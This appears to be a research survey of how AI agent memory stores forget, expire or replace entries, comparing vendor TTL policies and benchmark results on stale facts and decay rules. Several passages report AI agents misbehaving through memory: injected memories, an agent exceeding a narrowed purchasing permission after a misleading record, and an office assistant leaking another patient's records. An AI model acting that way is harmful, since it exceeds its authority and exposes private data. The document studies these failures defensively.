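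Most of the reasons these companies give concern accuracy, storage or compliance. GitHub's *Copilot Memory* says the 28-day limit is meant to keep stale information from harming agents' decisions. OpenSearch cites storage use and outdated memories, and Infosys cites storage and data-retention policies. Google's announcement, *Announcing customization features for Vertex AI Memory Bank*, presents the TTL as a way to give more control over how long an agent's memories last. Mem0 wants current context to rank above old context.

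AWS gives two examples of the problem it wants to solve. One customer-support agent treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved, and another agent repeated deployment advice from instructions that had been replaced. AWS also cites privacy law, and its code includes a separate function that deletes everything stored about one user on request.

None of these companies describes expiry as a way to keep an agent from learning about audits or accumulating risky strategies. They do discuss security, but they address it with other mechanisms. AWS tells customers to filter merged memories for harmful content. GitHub names maliciously injected memories among its biggest concerns and counters them with the citation check, which works from a memory's first day through its twenty-eighth.

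## Experiments on task performance: what forgetting saves and what it loses

GitHub's comparison of Copilot with and without memory didn't isolate the effect of the 28-day limit, and Mem0's test of decay had only four questions. Researchers have run larger experiments, most of which measure how well a system answers questions about old conversations after forgetting part of them. One measures how well agents perform tasks when they can consult records of earlier attempts.

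### Smaller stores with similar scores

Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on LTI-Bench, a synthetic dataset they built. It simulates 30 days of use in 10,780 interaction sequences, some of which contain contradictions. They measured how much each system retained of a user's critical facts, such as preferences and constraints, and of contextual information, such as topics of conversation. They also used LoCoMo, a public benchmark of questions about ten long conversations.

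| System | Critical facts kept | Contextual information kept | Storage used | LoCoMo multi-hop F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 16,000 tokens only | 50.2% | 44.8% | 100% | 5.17 |
| LangChain Memory | 71.2% | 65.3% | 100% | 25.75 |
| MemGPT | 75.6% | 62.8% | 85.3% | 9.46 |
| Mem0 | 78.4% | 69.1% | 100% | 28.37 |
| FadeMem | 82.1% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 29.43 |

A multi-hop question requires combining facts from different parts of a conversation. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

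FadeMem retained 3.7 percentage points more of the critical facts than Mem0 and scored 1.06 points higher on F1, with 45% less storage. Wei and colleagues give no margin of error for the F1 difference. Mem0 used 100% of the storage and still lost a fifth of the critical facts, so the retention figures presumably also reflect facts that a system failed to extract or find.

Decay can't take the credit for FadeMem's lead. Wei and colleagues removed three other parts of the system, one at a time, and repeated the multi-hop test:

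| Version | Multi-hop F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete FadeMem | 29.43 |
| Without conflict resolution | 22.88 |
| Without the two layers | 19.45 |
| Without merging of similar entries | 13.63 |

The FadeMem experiments never removed decay alone. Each reduced version kept decay and two of the other three parts, and all of them scored below Mem0, a system that kept all its memories. Merging mattered most, and it also saves storage. Some of the storage reduction may also come from FadeMem's limits of 1,000 and 500 entries on its layers.

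Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, changed only the forgetting step. They used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. They loaded all 500 histories into one graph, whose nodes are people, events, preferences and similar items, and whose edges are the relations between them. Then they scored every node:

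score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × turn decay

Recency halves every 90 days after the last access, and turn decay halves every 1,000 conversational turns after the node's creation. The other two terms grow logarithmically with the number of accesses and the number of edges. The software deletes nodes that score below 0.10. For example, a node with no edges and no counted accesses scores 0.044 + 0.050 = 0.094 after 270 days and 2,000 turns, which is below the threshold.

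One pass deleted 2,653 of the 27,021 nodes, or 9.8%, and shrank the store from 440.6 to 398.6 MB. F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.293. The share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference of about eight questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6, so the drop could be due to chance.

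Rusu and colleagues didn't compare their scoring formula with random deletion, though they call this their first priority for future work. Without the comparison, their result may show only that a large store can lose any tenth of its nodes without much harm.

Their experiment is also relevant to the argument that a smaller store makes useful entries easier to find. The system answered 45.4% of questions correctly when each question had a separate graph built from its own history. Merging the histories reduced that to 30.0% because of crowding, and deleting the lowest-scoring tenth of the nodes recovered none of the lost accuracy. Deleting more nodes might help, but Rusu and colleagues tested only one threshold.

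*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026), a paper on a memory system inspired by neuroscience, compared a simulated version of the system with and without decay, using 600 facts and 200 questions from LoCoMo over 14 simulated days. Precision at 5, the average share of the top five results that were relevant, was 0.139 with decay and 0.141 without. Ordinary similarity search, with no forgetting, scored 0.146.

Turning decay off also turned off several other daily processes, and 14 days is a short time. Still, the test showed no sign that decay helped the software find the right facts. Bering didn't measure how much storage space decay would save.

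Deleting entries also does little to shorten the text a model reads, because retrieval has already cut most of it. In Bering's tests on LongMemEval, a model that read each question's entire history answered 52.2% correctly and used an average of 105,669 input tokens. With only five retrieved facts, it answered 47.7% correctly and used 963 tokens. Deleting half the store would still leave five facts in the context. Deletion does save storage and search time, and in Rusu and colleagues' case the storage came to 42 MB across 500 histories.

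### Why a retention curve is not a task score

Bering also simulated how much of a store survives under different schedules. Each of ten runs began with 1,000 facts, and Bering measured how many were still retrievable at seven points between one hour and 30 days. Under a plain Ebbinghaus curve, none were retrievable by day 7. At day 30, a flashcard scheduling method, which reviews facts at chosen times, had kept 84%, while ZenBrain's combination of decay, reviews and other mechanisms had kept 14.8%.

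No agent in the simulation had to use the facts, so the results don't show which schedules work better. The numbers follow from the formulas and the chosen decay rates. A store that never forgets gets a perfect score by definition, even if half of its entries are stale.

A retention curve also gives every fact equal weight. Suppose the deployment agent has 1,000 entries and deletes 900 that it will never need again. It works as well as before, though its retention is only 10%. If it instead deletes only the lesson about pausing backups, the next migration fails even though retention is 99.9%.

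Retention and task scores can move in opposite directions. In a test on LoCoMo data, Bering added a nightly process, modelled on sleep, that strengthens some facts and weakens others. Retention on day 7 rose from 16.2% to 18.9%, but precision at 5 fell from 0.273 to 0.227. In a separate simulation with 500 synthetic facts and fast decay, ZenBrain without any of its protective mechanisms retained 1% after 60 days and had a precision of 0.901, while the complete version retained 78.4% with a precision of 0.851.

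Soft forgetting makes such a result possible because facts that all fade by the same amount keep their order, so the software can still return the right ones first.

### Choosing what to delete when space is limited

An operator with a fixed memory budget has to forget something, so the useful comparison is between forgetting rules. In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami compared six policies for bringing a store back under a limit on its total tokens:

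- delete the oldest entries first;
- delete the entries that have gone longest without use;
- delete the entries with the least estimated usefulness per token, after a penalty for private content;
- replace groups of similar episodes with summaries;
- delete entries at random;
- combine several of these, starting with a filter by age, then summarizing, then deleting by estimated usefulness.

His benchmark, FiFA, simulates groups of 15 to 30 agents that attend social gatherings, work on projects, learn new facts, handle crises and reflect on their past behaviour. Over 300 runs at five budget levels, the combined policy did best, with a score of about 0.911. The score is a weighted sum:

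score = 0.25 × coherence + 0.25 × goals completed + 0.20 × social recall + 0.15 × privacy + 0.15 × cost efficiency

Completed goals make up only a quarter of this total. The privacy term counts keeping data beyond its declared period as a violation, so forgetting raises the score by definition. A policy that improved privacy from 0.5 to 1 would gain 0.075 without helping an agent complete any more tasks. None of the six policies keeps everything, so the result supports combining several criteria under a budget but doesn't show that a budget helps.

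Alqithami also finds that deleting the least recently used entries is the best policy when the value of an entry falls exponentially with time. The lesson about backups doesn't meet that condition, because it will be worth as much at next year's migration as it was at the last one. His software protects the prerequisites of any goal that an agent is pursuing, but between migrations the agent has no goal that requires the lesson, so the software doesn't protect it.

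### Agents that copy their past attempts

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how three agents use experience to do a job better, which is different from answering questions about a conversation. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from hospital records (2,392 tasks), another plans the path of a car (2,000 tasks), and the third identifies attacks in network traffic (1,200 tasks). The agents mostly used GPT-4o-mini.

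Each agent began with 100 or 180 records, each consisting of a task and an attempt at it. For every new task, the software retrieved one to four records of similar tasks and placed them in the model's context as examples. Xiong and colleagues varied which new attempts the software added to the store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent did correctly.

| New attempts stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
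|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| All | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Those that match the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none. The agents tended to copy what they had done on similar tasks, including their mistakes, and the software then stored the copied mistakes as further examples. When the software stored only good attempts, copying improved the agents' work. The strict test in the last row stands in for a human reviewer. It compares attempts with a correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use often lacks.

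Xiong and colleagues then added rules for deleting records. One deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it too few times in a recent period, without directly considering the record's age. Another deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than a minimum number of times and the average quality of the work that followed is too low. A third condition combines the two rules.

This table starts from the strict store, with the number of records left at the end in brackets.

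| Deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| By use | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| By results | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| By use and results | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |

Deletion by use removed 60% to 83% of the records and left the scores about the same, while deletion by results removed only 12% to 28% and raised all three scores. Deletion by use targets records that the agent rarely needs, most of which do no harm if kept, whereas deletion by results targets records that the agent retrieves repeatedly and that lead to poor work.

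Xiong and colleagues traced the improvement on hospital records to the removal of records whose task looked like the new one but had to be done differently. Such a record was a poor example even if the original attempt had been correct. The deployment agent could have the same problem with a record of a successful migration on another type of database. The record is accurate and its age doesn't indicate whether it is useful, so only the results of relying on it show that it doesn't fit.

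The advantage depends on a reliable judge. When a language model judged the work without access to the right answer, deletion by results reduced the network agent's score from 60.67 to 53.08 and the driving agent's from 37.04 to 34.02. The hospital agent's score rose slightly, from 31.35 to 32.04. Deletion by use lowered each agent's score by about one point or less, because counting retrievals doesn't require judging the work. A team without a good measure of success is therefore safer with a rule based on use, at least when its agents do many similar tasks.

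No rule in this experiment deletes records purely because they are old. The closest test of that is Wei and colleagues' baseline, which keeps only the latest 16,000 tokens and lost half of the critical facts. The baseline has no store of older material to search, so it probably makes expiry by age look worse than it would in a normal memory system.

### What an agent loses with its lessons

The agents that stored no new attempts give a rough idea of how much worse an agent would do if it lost everything it had learned on the job. They did 22 points worse than agents with the strict store on hospital records, 10 points worse on driving and 3 points worse on network attacks. Xiong and colleagues withheld new records from the start instead of deleting them later, but an agent whose new records were all deleted would presumably fall to about the same level.

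Yet the agents did almost as well after deletion by use removed most of their records, probably because the records overlap. Many of the 2,392 questions about the same hospital database call for similar code, so if the software deletes one example, another can take its place. The deployment agent, however, has only one note about pausing backups, so no other note could replace it.

Most of these records also differ from lessons written in words. They show the agent what it did on an earlier task, whereas a lesson such as "the migration fails unless backups are paused" gives a reason and a remedy. The strict test stores only successful attempts, so it would exclude the failed migration from which the agent learned this. Storing all attempts would include the failure, but apparently without a label warning the agent not to copy it.

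There is less evidence about the effects of forgetting failures. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more by becoming cautious after failures, but the experiment didn't involve a memory store. A direct test would store failures with their explanations, delete these records from half of the agents, and count how often each group repeated the mistakes.

None of the experiments described here isolates the harm from losing a lesson that an agent rarely needs. Xiong and colleagues came closest when they sorted the tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group after another. The agents performed about as well as they had on the unsorted tasks, and in the hospital records tasks, deletion by use and results did better than deletion by results alone. But the agents never returned to an earlier group, so an agent that had deleted every record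 from the first group would have done no worse on the third. Repeating the first group at the end would have shown whether the agents had lost useful knowledge.

Deletion by use would probably remove the lesson about backups within the first period without a migration. Deletion by results would keep it, because the agent would have retrieved it too rarely to reach the minimum number of uses. Combining the rules would remove that protection. The combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so it apparently deleted records that failed only one test, although the formula that Xiong and colleagues print requires a record to fail both.

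To test rarely needed lessons, researchers could give a deployment agent one migration, hundreds of ordinary releases and then a second migration. Repeating this with many lessons would let them compare how often agents under each forgetting rule repeated the failure from the first migration. They would also need to report how severe each failure was, because a broken database matters more than a slow release.

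### Why questions about conversations miss the problem

LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure recall of conversations, which is a poor guide to the value of such lessons. LongMemEval's six question types cover facts the user stated, information the assistant gave, the user's preferences, facts that changed, facts spread over several sessions, and the order or timing of events. A system can do well on all six even if it keeps repeating its earlier mistakes.

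A question about a conversation also gives the system something to search for. If a user asks which database the team chose, the word "database" helps the software find the entry. An agent about to start a migration may have no reason to search for "backups" unless it already knows that backups are a problem. It has to connect the lesson to the task by itself and then act on it, so it could answer "What did we learn about backups?" correctly and still forget to pause them before the migration.

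The usual scoring method also hides rare losses. In a benchmark with 500 equally weighted questions, forgetting a lesson that matters once lowers the score by 0.2 points. Rusu and colleagues' confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 3.8 points, or 19 questions, so a 0.2-point loss would be too small to detect. Equal weighting would also make a failed migration count the same as a forgotten breakfast preference.

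Longer histories alone wouldn't fix this. LongMemEval's conversations span about 33 months, enough for two or three annual migrations, but its questions are about what people and assistants said.

### Which rules beat keeping everything

The next table compares each rule with a system that doesn't delete or fade its entries. For the three agents that learn from past attempts, that system uses the same agent, store and judge but deletes nothing. The ranges cover all three agents.

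| Forgetting rule | Reduction in storage | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FadeMem, against Mem0 | 45% | +1.06 points of F1 on multi-hop questions |
| Pruning the graph by recency, use, links and age | 9.5% | −1.6 points judged correct, possibly chance |
| ZenBrain's decay and other daily steps | not measured | −0.2 points of precision |
| Deletion by use, known answers | 60% to 83% of records | −1.5 to +0.2 points |
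| Deletion by results, known answers | 12% to 28% of records | +0.9 to +4.3 points |
| Deletion by use and results, known answers | 73% to 90% of records | −1.1 to +4.0 points |
| Deletion by results, judged by a language model | from 12% fewer records to 3% more | −7.6 to +0.7 points |

Deleting memories based on their results, with a reliable judge, is the only rule that improved the work of all three agents. FadeMem also beat a system that kept everything, but only by one point, and it used several mechanisms besides decay. The other rules mainly save space. None of these experiments shows that a timer or a decay schedule improves task performance by itself. Most of them also ran for too few simulated days, or had too much repetition between tasks, to show how much such a rule would harm an agent with one irreplaceable lesson.

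The gains look much larger if "keeping everything" includes every failed attempt. The hospital agent scored 13.04 when it stored all its attempts and 42.65 with strict selection and deletion based on results. About 26 of those 30 points came from not storing bad attempts, and so did nearly all of the driving agent's improvement. The network agent was the only one for which deletion contributed more than selection, with 4.3 points against 3.3.

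## Benchmarks of outdated memories: age against replacement

The experiments on task performance rarely show whether a wrong answer came from an outdated entry. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure this directly. Researchers can use them to compare two signs that an entry is no longer true: its age and the arrival of a newer entry that replaces it.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 facts from Wikidata, a public database, that changed between 2010 and 2020. They include athletes' teams, politicians' posts and companies' owners, and most changed only once. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. Murshed wrote each version as a sentence, loaded the sentences into a store in date order, and asked questions such as which team Sagan rides for now. Murshed used 424 of the facts to tune the rules and the other 468 to produce the results.

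| Rule | Current version first | Outdated version first | Old and new versions both in top five | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Similarity plus a bonus for recency | 78.4% | 20.3% | 93.6% | 995 |
| Re-ranking the two most similar by date | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Overwriting when the wording is similar | 85.9% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 513 |
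| Overwriting when the subject's name matches | 97.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 467 |

In the remaining cases, the first result was about the wrong fact. Similarity search did no better than chance because both sentences about Sagan match the question roughly equally well.

The recency bonus is the closest of these rules to a decay schedule, and *Generative Agents* ranks entries similarly. The bonus applies to every recent sentence in the store, including ones about other people. A bonus large enough to lift the new version every time would presumably also lift unrelated sentences. Re-ranking compares the dates of only the two sentences most similar to the question, which are usually two versions of the same fact. The 14-point difference suggests that dates work better for choosing between versions than for scoring the whole store.

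Murshed didn't test a TTL. Every fact in the test changed and the newer version always reached the store, so the newest version was correct by design. A real store also holds facts that haven't changed. If one person has held a job since 2011 and someone else held a different job from 2015 to 2018, only the first job is current, but a TTL would delete it sooner because it is older.

Re-ranking also did much worse on the 45 facts with three or more versions, where it put the current version first only 53.3% of the time, while overwriting by name still scored 95.6%. With that many versions, both of the sentences that re-ranking compared could be outdated. Re-ranking would have the same problem with a staging database that moves every few months.

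### Old versions in the model's context

Re-ranking reorders the results but removes none, so the old version usually reaches the model along with the new one. To measure the effect, Murshed gave the top five results to two language models and asked the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with and without the year beside each sentence.

| Rule | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
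|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Re-ranking by date | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwriting by name | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Without dates, re-ranking made Qwen's answers worse, even though it put the current version first twice as often. When Murshed reversed the order of the five sentences, re-ranking went from 22.9 points worse than similarity search to 13.9 points better. Qwen's answers evidently depended on where the current version appeared in the list.

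A second comparison isolates the effect of the old versions. Murshed built two rules that returned the same sentence first for all 468 questions. The first rule left old versions in the other four places, and the second overwrote them. Qwen answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% with them overwritten. GLM-4.6 scored 68.4% and 97.9%.

Showing the year nearly eliminated these gaps, so a team that can trust its dates may not need to delete old versions. But telling a model which version is newer isn't always enough. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. For 74 questions, they first supplied the current statement with three unrelated ones, then swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version. Accuracy fell from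 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. Every wrong answer after the swap was the outdated one.

That experiment may overstate the problem for an agent's own notes, because many of the updates were false in the real world. In one example, the first statement is that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and the later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it. The models may have preferred the old answer because they had learned it in training, and they would have no such reason to prefer an old staging address.

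Both studies still show a weakness in soft forgetting. A decay schedule that moves the old address from first to third place leaves it in the context whenever the software retrieves three or more entries. The software also needs to exclude the old address or label it as replaced.

### Matching entries that use different names

Overwriting depends on matching entries about the same fact, which was easy in the first test because every sentence contained the subject's full name. People are less consistent in their notes, and might write "Marcelo Ebrard" once and then "Ebrard". Murshed therefore repeated the test with shortened names in the later sentences.

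| Rule | Current version first, full names | Current version first, shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Similarity plus a bonus for recency | 78.4% | 41.9% |
| Re-ranking by date | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwriting, exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overwriting, similar wording | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Overwriting, with a list of short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| The same list, applied to the question as well | 99.4% | 91.2% |

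Exact matching treated the sentence about "Ebrard" as a new fact and kept the old sentence, which matched the full name in the question better. It returned an outdated version 80.8% of the time. The recency bonus instead ranked a sentence about the wrong fact first 38.2% of the time.

Replacement is therefore better than age only when the matching is good. A language model didn't solve the matching problem in Murshed's test, where GLM-4.6 compared each new sentence with four stored candidates and decided which, if any, described the same fact. The current version then came first 84.6% of the time with full names and 45.9% with shortened ones, mostly because the model declined to merge sentences that described the same fact. The deployment agent could avoid much of this problem by filing each address under a fixed label, so that notes about "staging", "the staging DB" and "the rehearsal database"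 all update the same entry.

### Wrong dates, late reports and shipped systems

Re-ranking relies on the dates of entries, while overwriting by name relies on their order of arrival. When Murshed shuffled the dates, re-ranking fell from 92.5% to 48.4% and overwriting stayed at 97.2%. Shuffling the order of arrival instead left re-ranking unchanged and reduced overwriting to 47.2%.

Late reports are a more realistic version of the second problem. If a colleague forwards last month's email to the deployment agent five days after the staging database moves, simple overwriting replaces the new address with the old one. In Murshed's test, the score for overwriting fell to 87.5% when the old version arrived last for a tenth of the facts, and to 72.9% when it arrived last for a quarter. The error is hard to notice because the store holds only the outdated version.

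Overwriting an entry only when the incoming one has a later date restored the score to 97.2%. This requires the date on which the fact was true. If the software dates the forwarded email by its day of arrival, the old address still overwrites the new one.

Murshed also ran released systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, which uses the same graph design as Zep, correctly marked old facts as invalid in 157 of 179 cases. Its default search ignored those marks, so it ranked the current version first only 34.7% of the time. That rose to 83.3% when Murshed made the search put valid facts first. Version 2.0.11 of Mem0 never updated or deleted an old memory when it received a new one, although an earlier release did. A team that relies on new memories replacing old ones should therefore test what its search returns after an update.

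Replacement can also delete too much. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes the five stored facts closest to each new one. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the current version of the fact came first 95.3% of the time. Qwen2.5 14B sometimes deleted facts about people the new sentence didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the questions none of the returned entries contained any version of the fact.

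### Notes that look newer than they are

If models choose between versions by date, a wrong date can make an outdated note more convincing. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their 150 scenarios, a calendar lists a meeting in Room B, a stored note lists it in Room A, and the model has to choose a room. Without the note, each model was right at least 98% of the time.

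| Model size | Followed a plain outdated note | Followed the most convincing version of the note | Average effect of a newer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | +26 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | +15 points |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | +52 points |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | +56 points |

The larger models ignored a plain outdated note but were the most likely to follow one that appeared newer than the calendar. A difference of one day was enough, and larger differences added little. In a separate test, the larger models read the dates correctly. The increase in following the note disappeared when the note kept a label identifying it as a note.

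Hu and Ramachandran set the dates themselves and did not test renewal on access, but their result suggests it is risky. Suppose the deployment agent stores the new staging address on day 20, and on day 21 the software retrieves the old address and restarts its clock. If the software also shows the model the restarted date, the old address appears one day newer than its replacement. Re-ranking by that date would put the old address first, and a model like the larger ones in this study might then use it. To prevent this, the software should store the date of the last retrieval separately from the date someone last observed or confirmed the fact. It should include only the second date in the context and use only that date to choose between versions.

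Labelling every item with its source and date raised accuracy from 37% to 90% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 95% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the outdated item brought all four models to between 95% and 100%. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and they read fixed prompts instead of using a working memory store. The effect also may not keep growing with model size. In the Llama family, a newer date added 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 53 at 3 billion and 41 at 8 billion.

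### Changes that make another entry outdated

An entry can also become outdated without anyone contradicting it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. Chao and colleagues placed the two remarks in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario:

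- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request with an outdated premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day;
- an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Half of the scenarios resembled the cycling example, in which a change in one part of a person's life affects another. In those scenarios, Gemini answered 69% of the direct questions correctly but only 55% of the ordinary requests and 14% of the requests with an outdated premise. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

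LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the later remark for 77.5% of the requests with an outdated premise, but the model still answered 99.0% of those requests wrongly. LightMem also rarely revised the older entry when the later remark arrived. It recalled three entries, which included the older one in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

Comparing dates wouldn't help much here, because a note about a broken leg isn't a newer version of a note about cycling. The injury is also temporary, so deleting the cycling note would lose information that will probably be true again in a few months. It would make more sense to put an expiry date on the injury note and suspend the cycling note until that date.

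Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes such judgments when new information arrives. It searches for older entries that the change might affect, and a language model classifies each one as still valid, outdated, in need of replacement or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% on the benchmark, compared with 8.7% for the same model without it. It remained weak on ordinary requests, scoring 32% for changes to the same fact and 43% for indirect changes. The same team designed the benchmark and the prototype, so an independent test would be more convincing.

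### Conclusions that rest on an outdated fact

An agent may also have drawn conclusions from a fact before it changed. Suppose the deployment agent notes on day 15 that copying the test data takes an hour, because the staging database is in a nearby data centre. When the team moves the database on day 20, the agent should doubt this conclusion as well as the address. Under a 30-day TTL, the address expires on day 30 but the conclusion stays until day 45, so for 15 days the agent has the conclusion without the address it was based on.

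Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that links each fact to the entries that depend on it. When new evidence replaces a fact, the system marks the old fact as superseded, a claim based on that fact as needing verification, and a decision based on the claim as useful only for questions about the past. It keeps the text of all three. The same links could work with a timer, so that when the staging address expires, the software flags the note about copying for a check.

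Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best other system. Most of this lead came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, errors on the 100 questions of this kind rose from 3 to 50. Removing propagation to dependent entries raised errors across all 300 questions from 3 to 11, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

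Propagation had little chance to make a difference in this test because each case had only six older entries and the model saw up to five entries at a time, so the new evidence was nearly always in view. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, whereas a working agent would have to record them as it drew each conclusion. The case for invalidating dependent conclusions therefore rests mainly on logic so far.

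The same test shows a drawback of rewriting old entries in place. A system that did so correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

### Decay rates for different kinds of fact

Bhandari and colleagues, who set an entry's decay rate by its kind, named their system ScrubJay-MEM after a bird that hides food. In a 1998 experiment, scrub jays went back for worms while the worms were fresh, and for peanuts once the worms had had time to rot. The system calculates an entry's usefulness as

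U = V × e^(−π × age / τ)

- V is the entry's basic value.
- π is its perishability, about 0.05 for stable knowledge and 0.9 for passing details.
- τ is the period for which the entry is likely to be useful.

The half-life is τ × ln 2 / π. If τ is 10 days, stable knowledge has a half-life of 139 days and a passing detail 7.7 days. If the language model that estimates π and τ doesn't return a valid answer, the software uses keywords instead, so a note containing "today" gets a π of 0.9 and one containing "how to" gets 0.3. Later information can change the π and τ of related entries.

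Bhandari and colleagues built a test of how well systems handle time gaps they have not encountered before. ScrubJay-MEM scored +0.108, while the simpler retrieval systems scored −0.022 or lower. Removing ScrubJay-MEM's decay component cut its score by a factor of 5.7, to about 0.02, but did not reduce its accuracy at detecting stale entries. ScrubJay-MEM lost its advantage on tasks in which a newer statement replaces an older one. Setting a decay rate for each kind of fact may therefore help an agent judge how long facts of that kind usually last, but not whether a particular fact has changed.

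### Permissions, where the newest statement may not count

Most of these benchmarks use encyclopedic facts or details of a person's life. None covers live permissions, such as a real deployment right that a manager can withdraw while the agent is working. Permissions are also rare in the wider literature. *Always-On Agents* found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with an agent's authority.

Cerruti and colleagues ran the closest test, which simulated permissions in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. A later record in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and the agent places a $6,000 order for them.

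Always using the newest statement would cause the same mistake. The purchasing record is newer than the approver's amendment, but it doesn't grant permission for anything. To replace a permission correctly, software has to check who made each statement as well as when.

Cerruti and colleagues also compared ways of updating structured permission records. When models updated the records one step at a time, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorized requests. Rebuilding the records from the full history every three steps reduced this to 4.3%. The rate also depended on when the rebuild happened. In one procurement test, it was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading statements, but 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. Rebuilding also requires the original history, so if a service deleted raw events after 90 days, a rebuild could go back only that far. The researchers tested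 four defences against false permissions, none of which was a timer.

### When a clock still helps

The tests of replacement always put evidence of the change in the store, but in practice that evidence often never arrives. The team may announce the database move in a meeting that the agent doesn't attend, or the manager who gave the deployment permission may leave the company. Nothing in the store then contradicts the outdated entry, so a system that re-ranks or overwrites entries will still return it. The only warning signs in the store are the entry's age and its kind, the same two cues a scrub jay uses to judge whether the worms it buried have rotted.

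Hu and Ramachandran also tested this situation by giving the models an outdated note and no other information. The models followed the note 92% to 100% of the time. Without it, they chose correctly about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three options. Expiring a note can therefore prevent a confident mistake, but it doesn't supply the right answer. If the agent can't check an expired staging address, it may still be useful to show it the address, marked with the date someone last confirmed it.

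A clock and replacement also work well together, because the clock only has to cover the changes that the store misses. If facts change at a constant rate h and the store misses a share m of the changes at random, an entry that nothing has replaced reaches a risk ε of being stale after

−ln(1 − ε) / (mh)

If the store catches nine changes in ten, each entry can last ten times as long at the same risk. With the rates assumed earlier and a 5% limit, the staging address could last 187 days instead of 19. The lesson about backups could last 562 days instead of 56, which is long enough to reach the next yearly migration. The deployment permission still has to expire after 4.6 days if the store receives no notice of withdrawn permissions.

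## Experiments on safety: accumulated memories and their removal

A memory store can make an agent less safe even when its entries are accurate and nobody has attacked it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that has filed notes about a medical practice's patients for several months. When one diabetic patient asks about medication, the software retrieves another diabetic patient's records because they match the question, and the assistant includes details from them in its reply. The paper calls this kind of failure temporal memory contamination.

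If such failures become more common as the store grows, a rule that keeps the store small might prevent some of them. Some researchers have let ordinary memories accumulate to test whether failures become more common. Others have planted harmful entries and measured how well a system removes them.

### The same questions put to a growing store

Counting an agent's violations over time doesn't show whether its memory causes them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company. The agent's violations increased, but so did those of an agent without memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and the emails were becoming more sensitive.

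To separate the two causes, the researchers built a memory store from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on. At each size, they gave the agent the same 40 test messages, called probes, without saving its replies, and they also ran each probe with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the agent without memory did not, and the unsafe content matched something in a retrieved entry. Violations included leaking private information, approving something without authority, and contradicting established facts.

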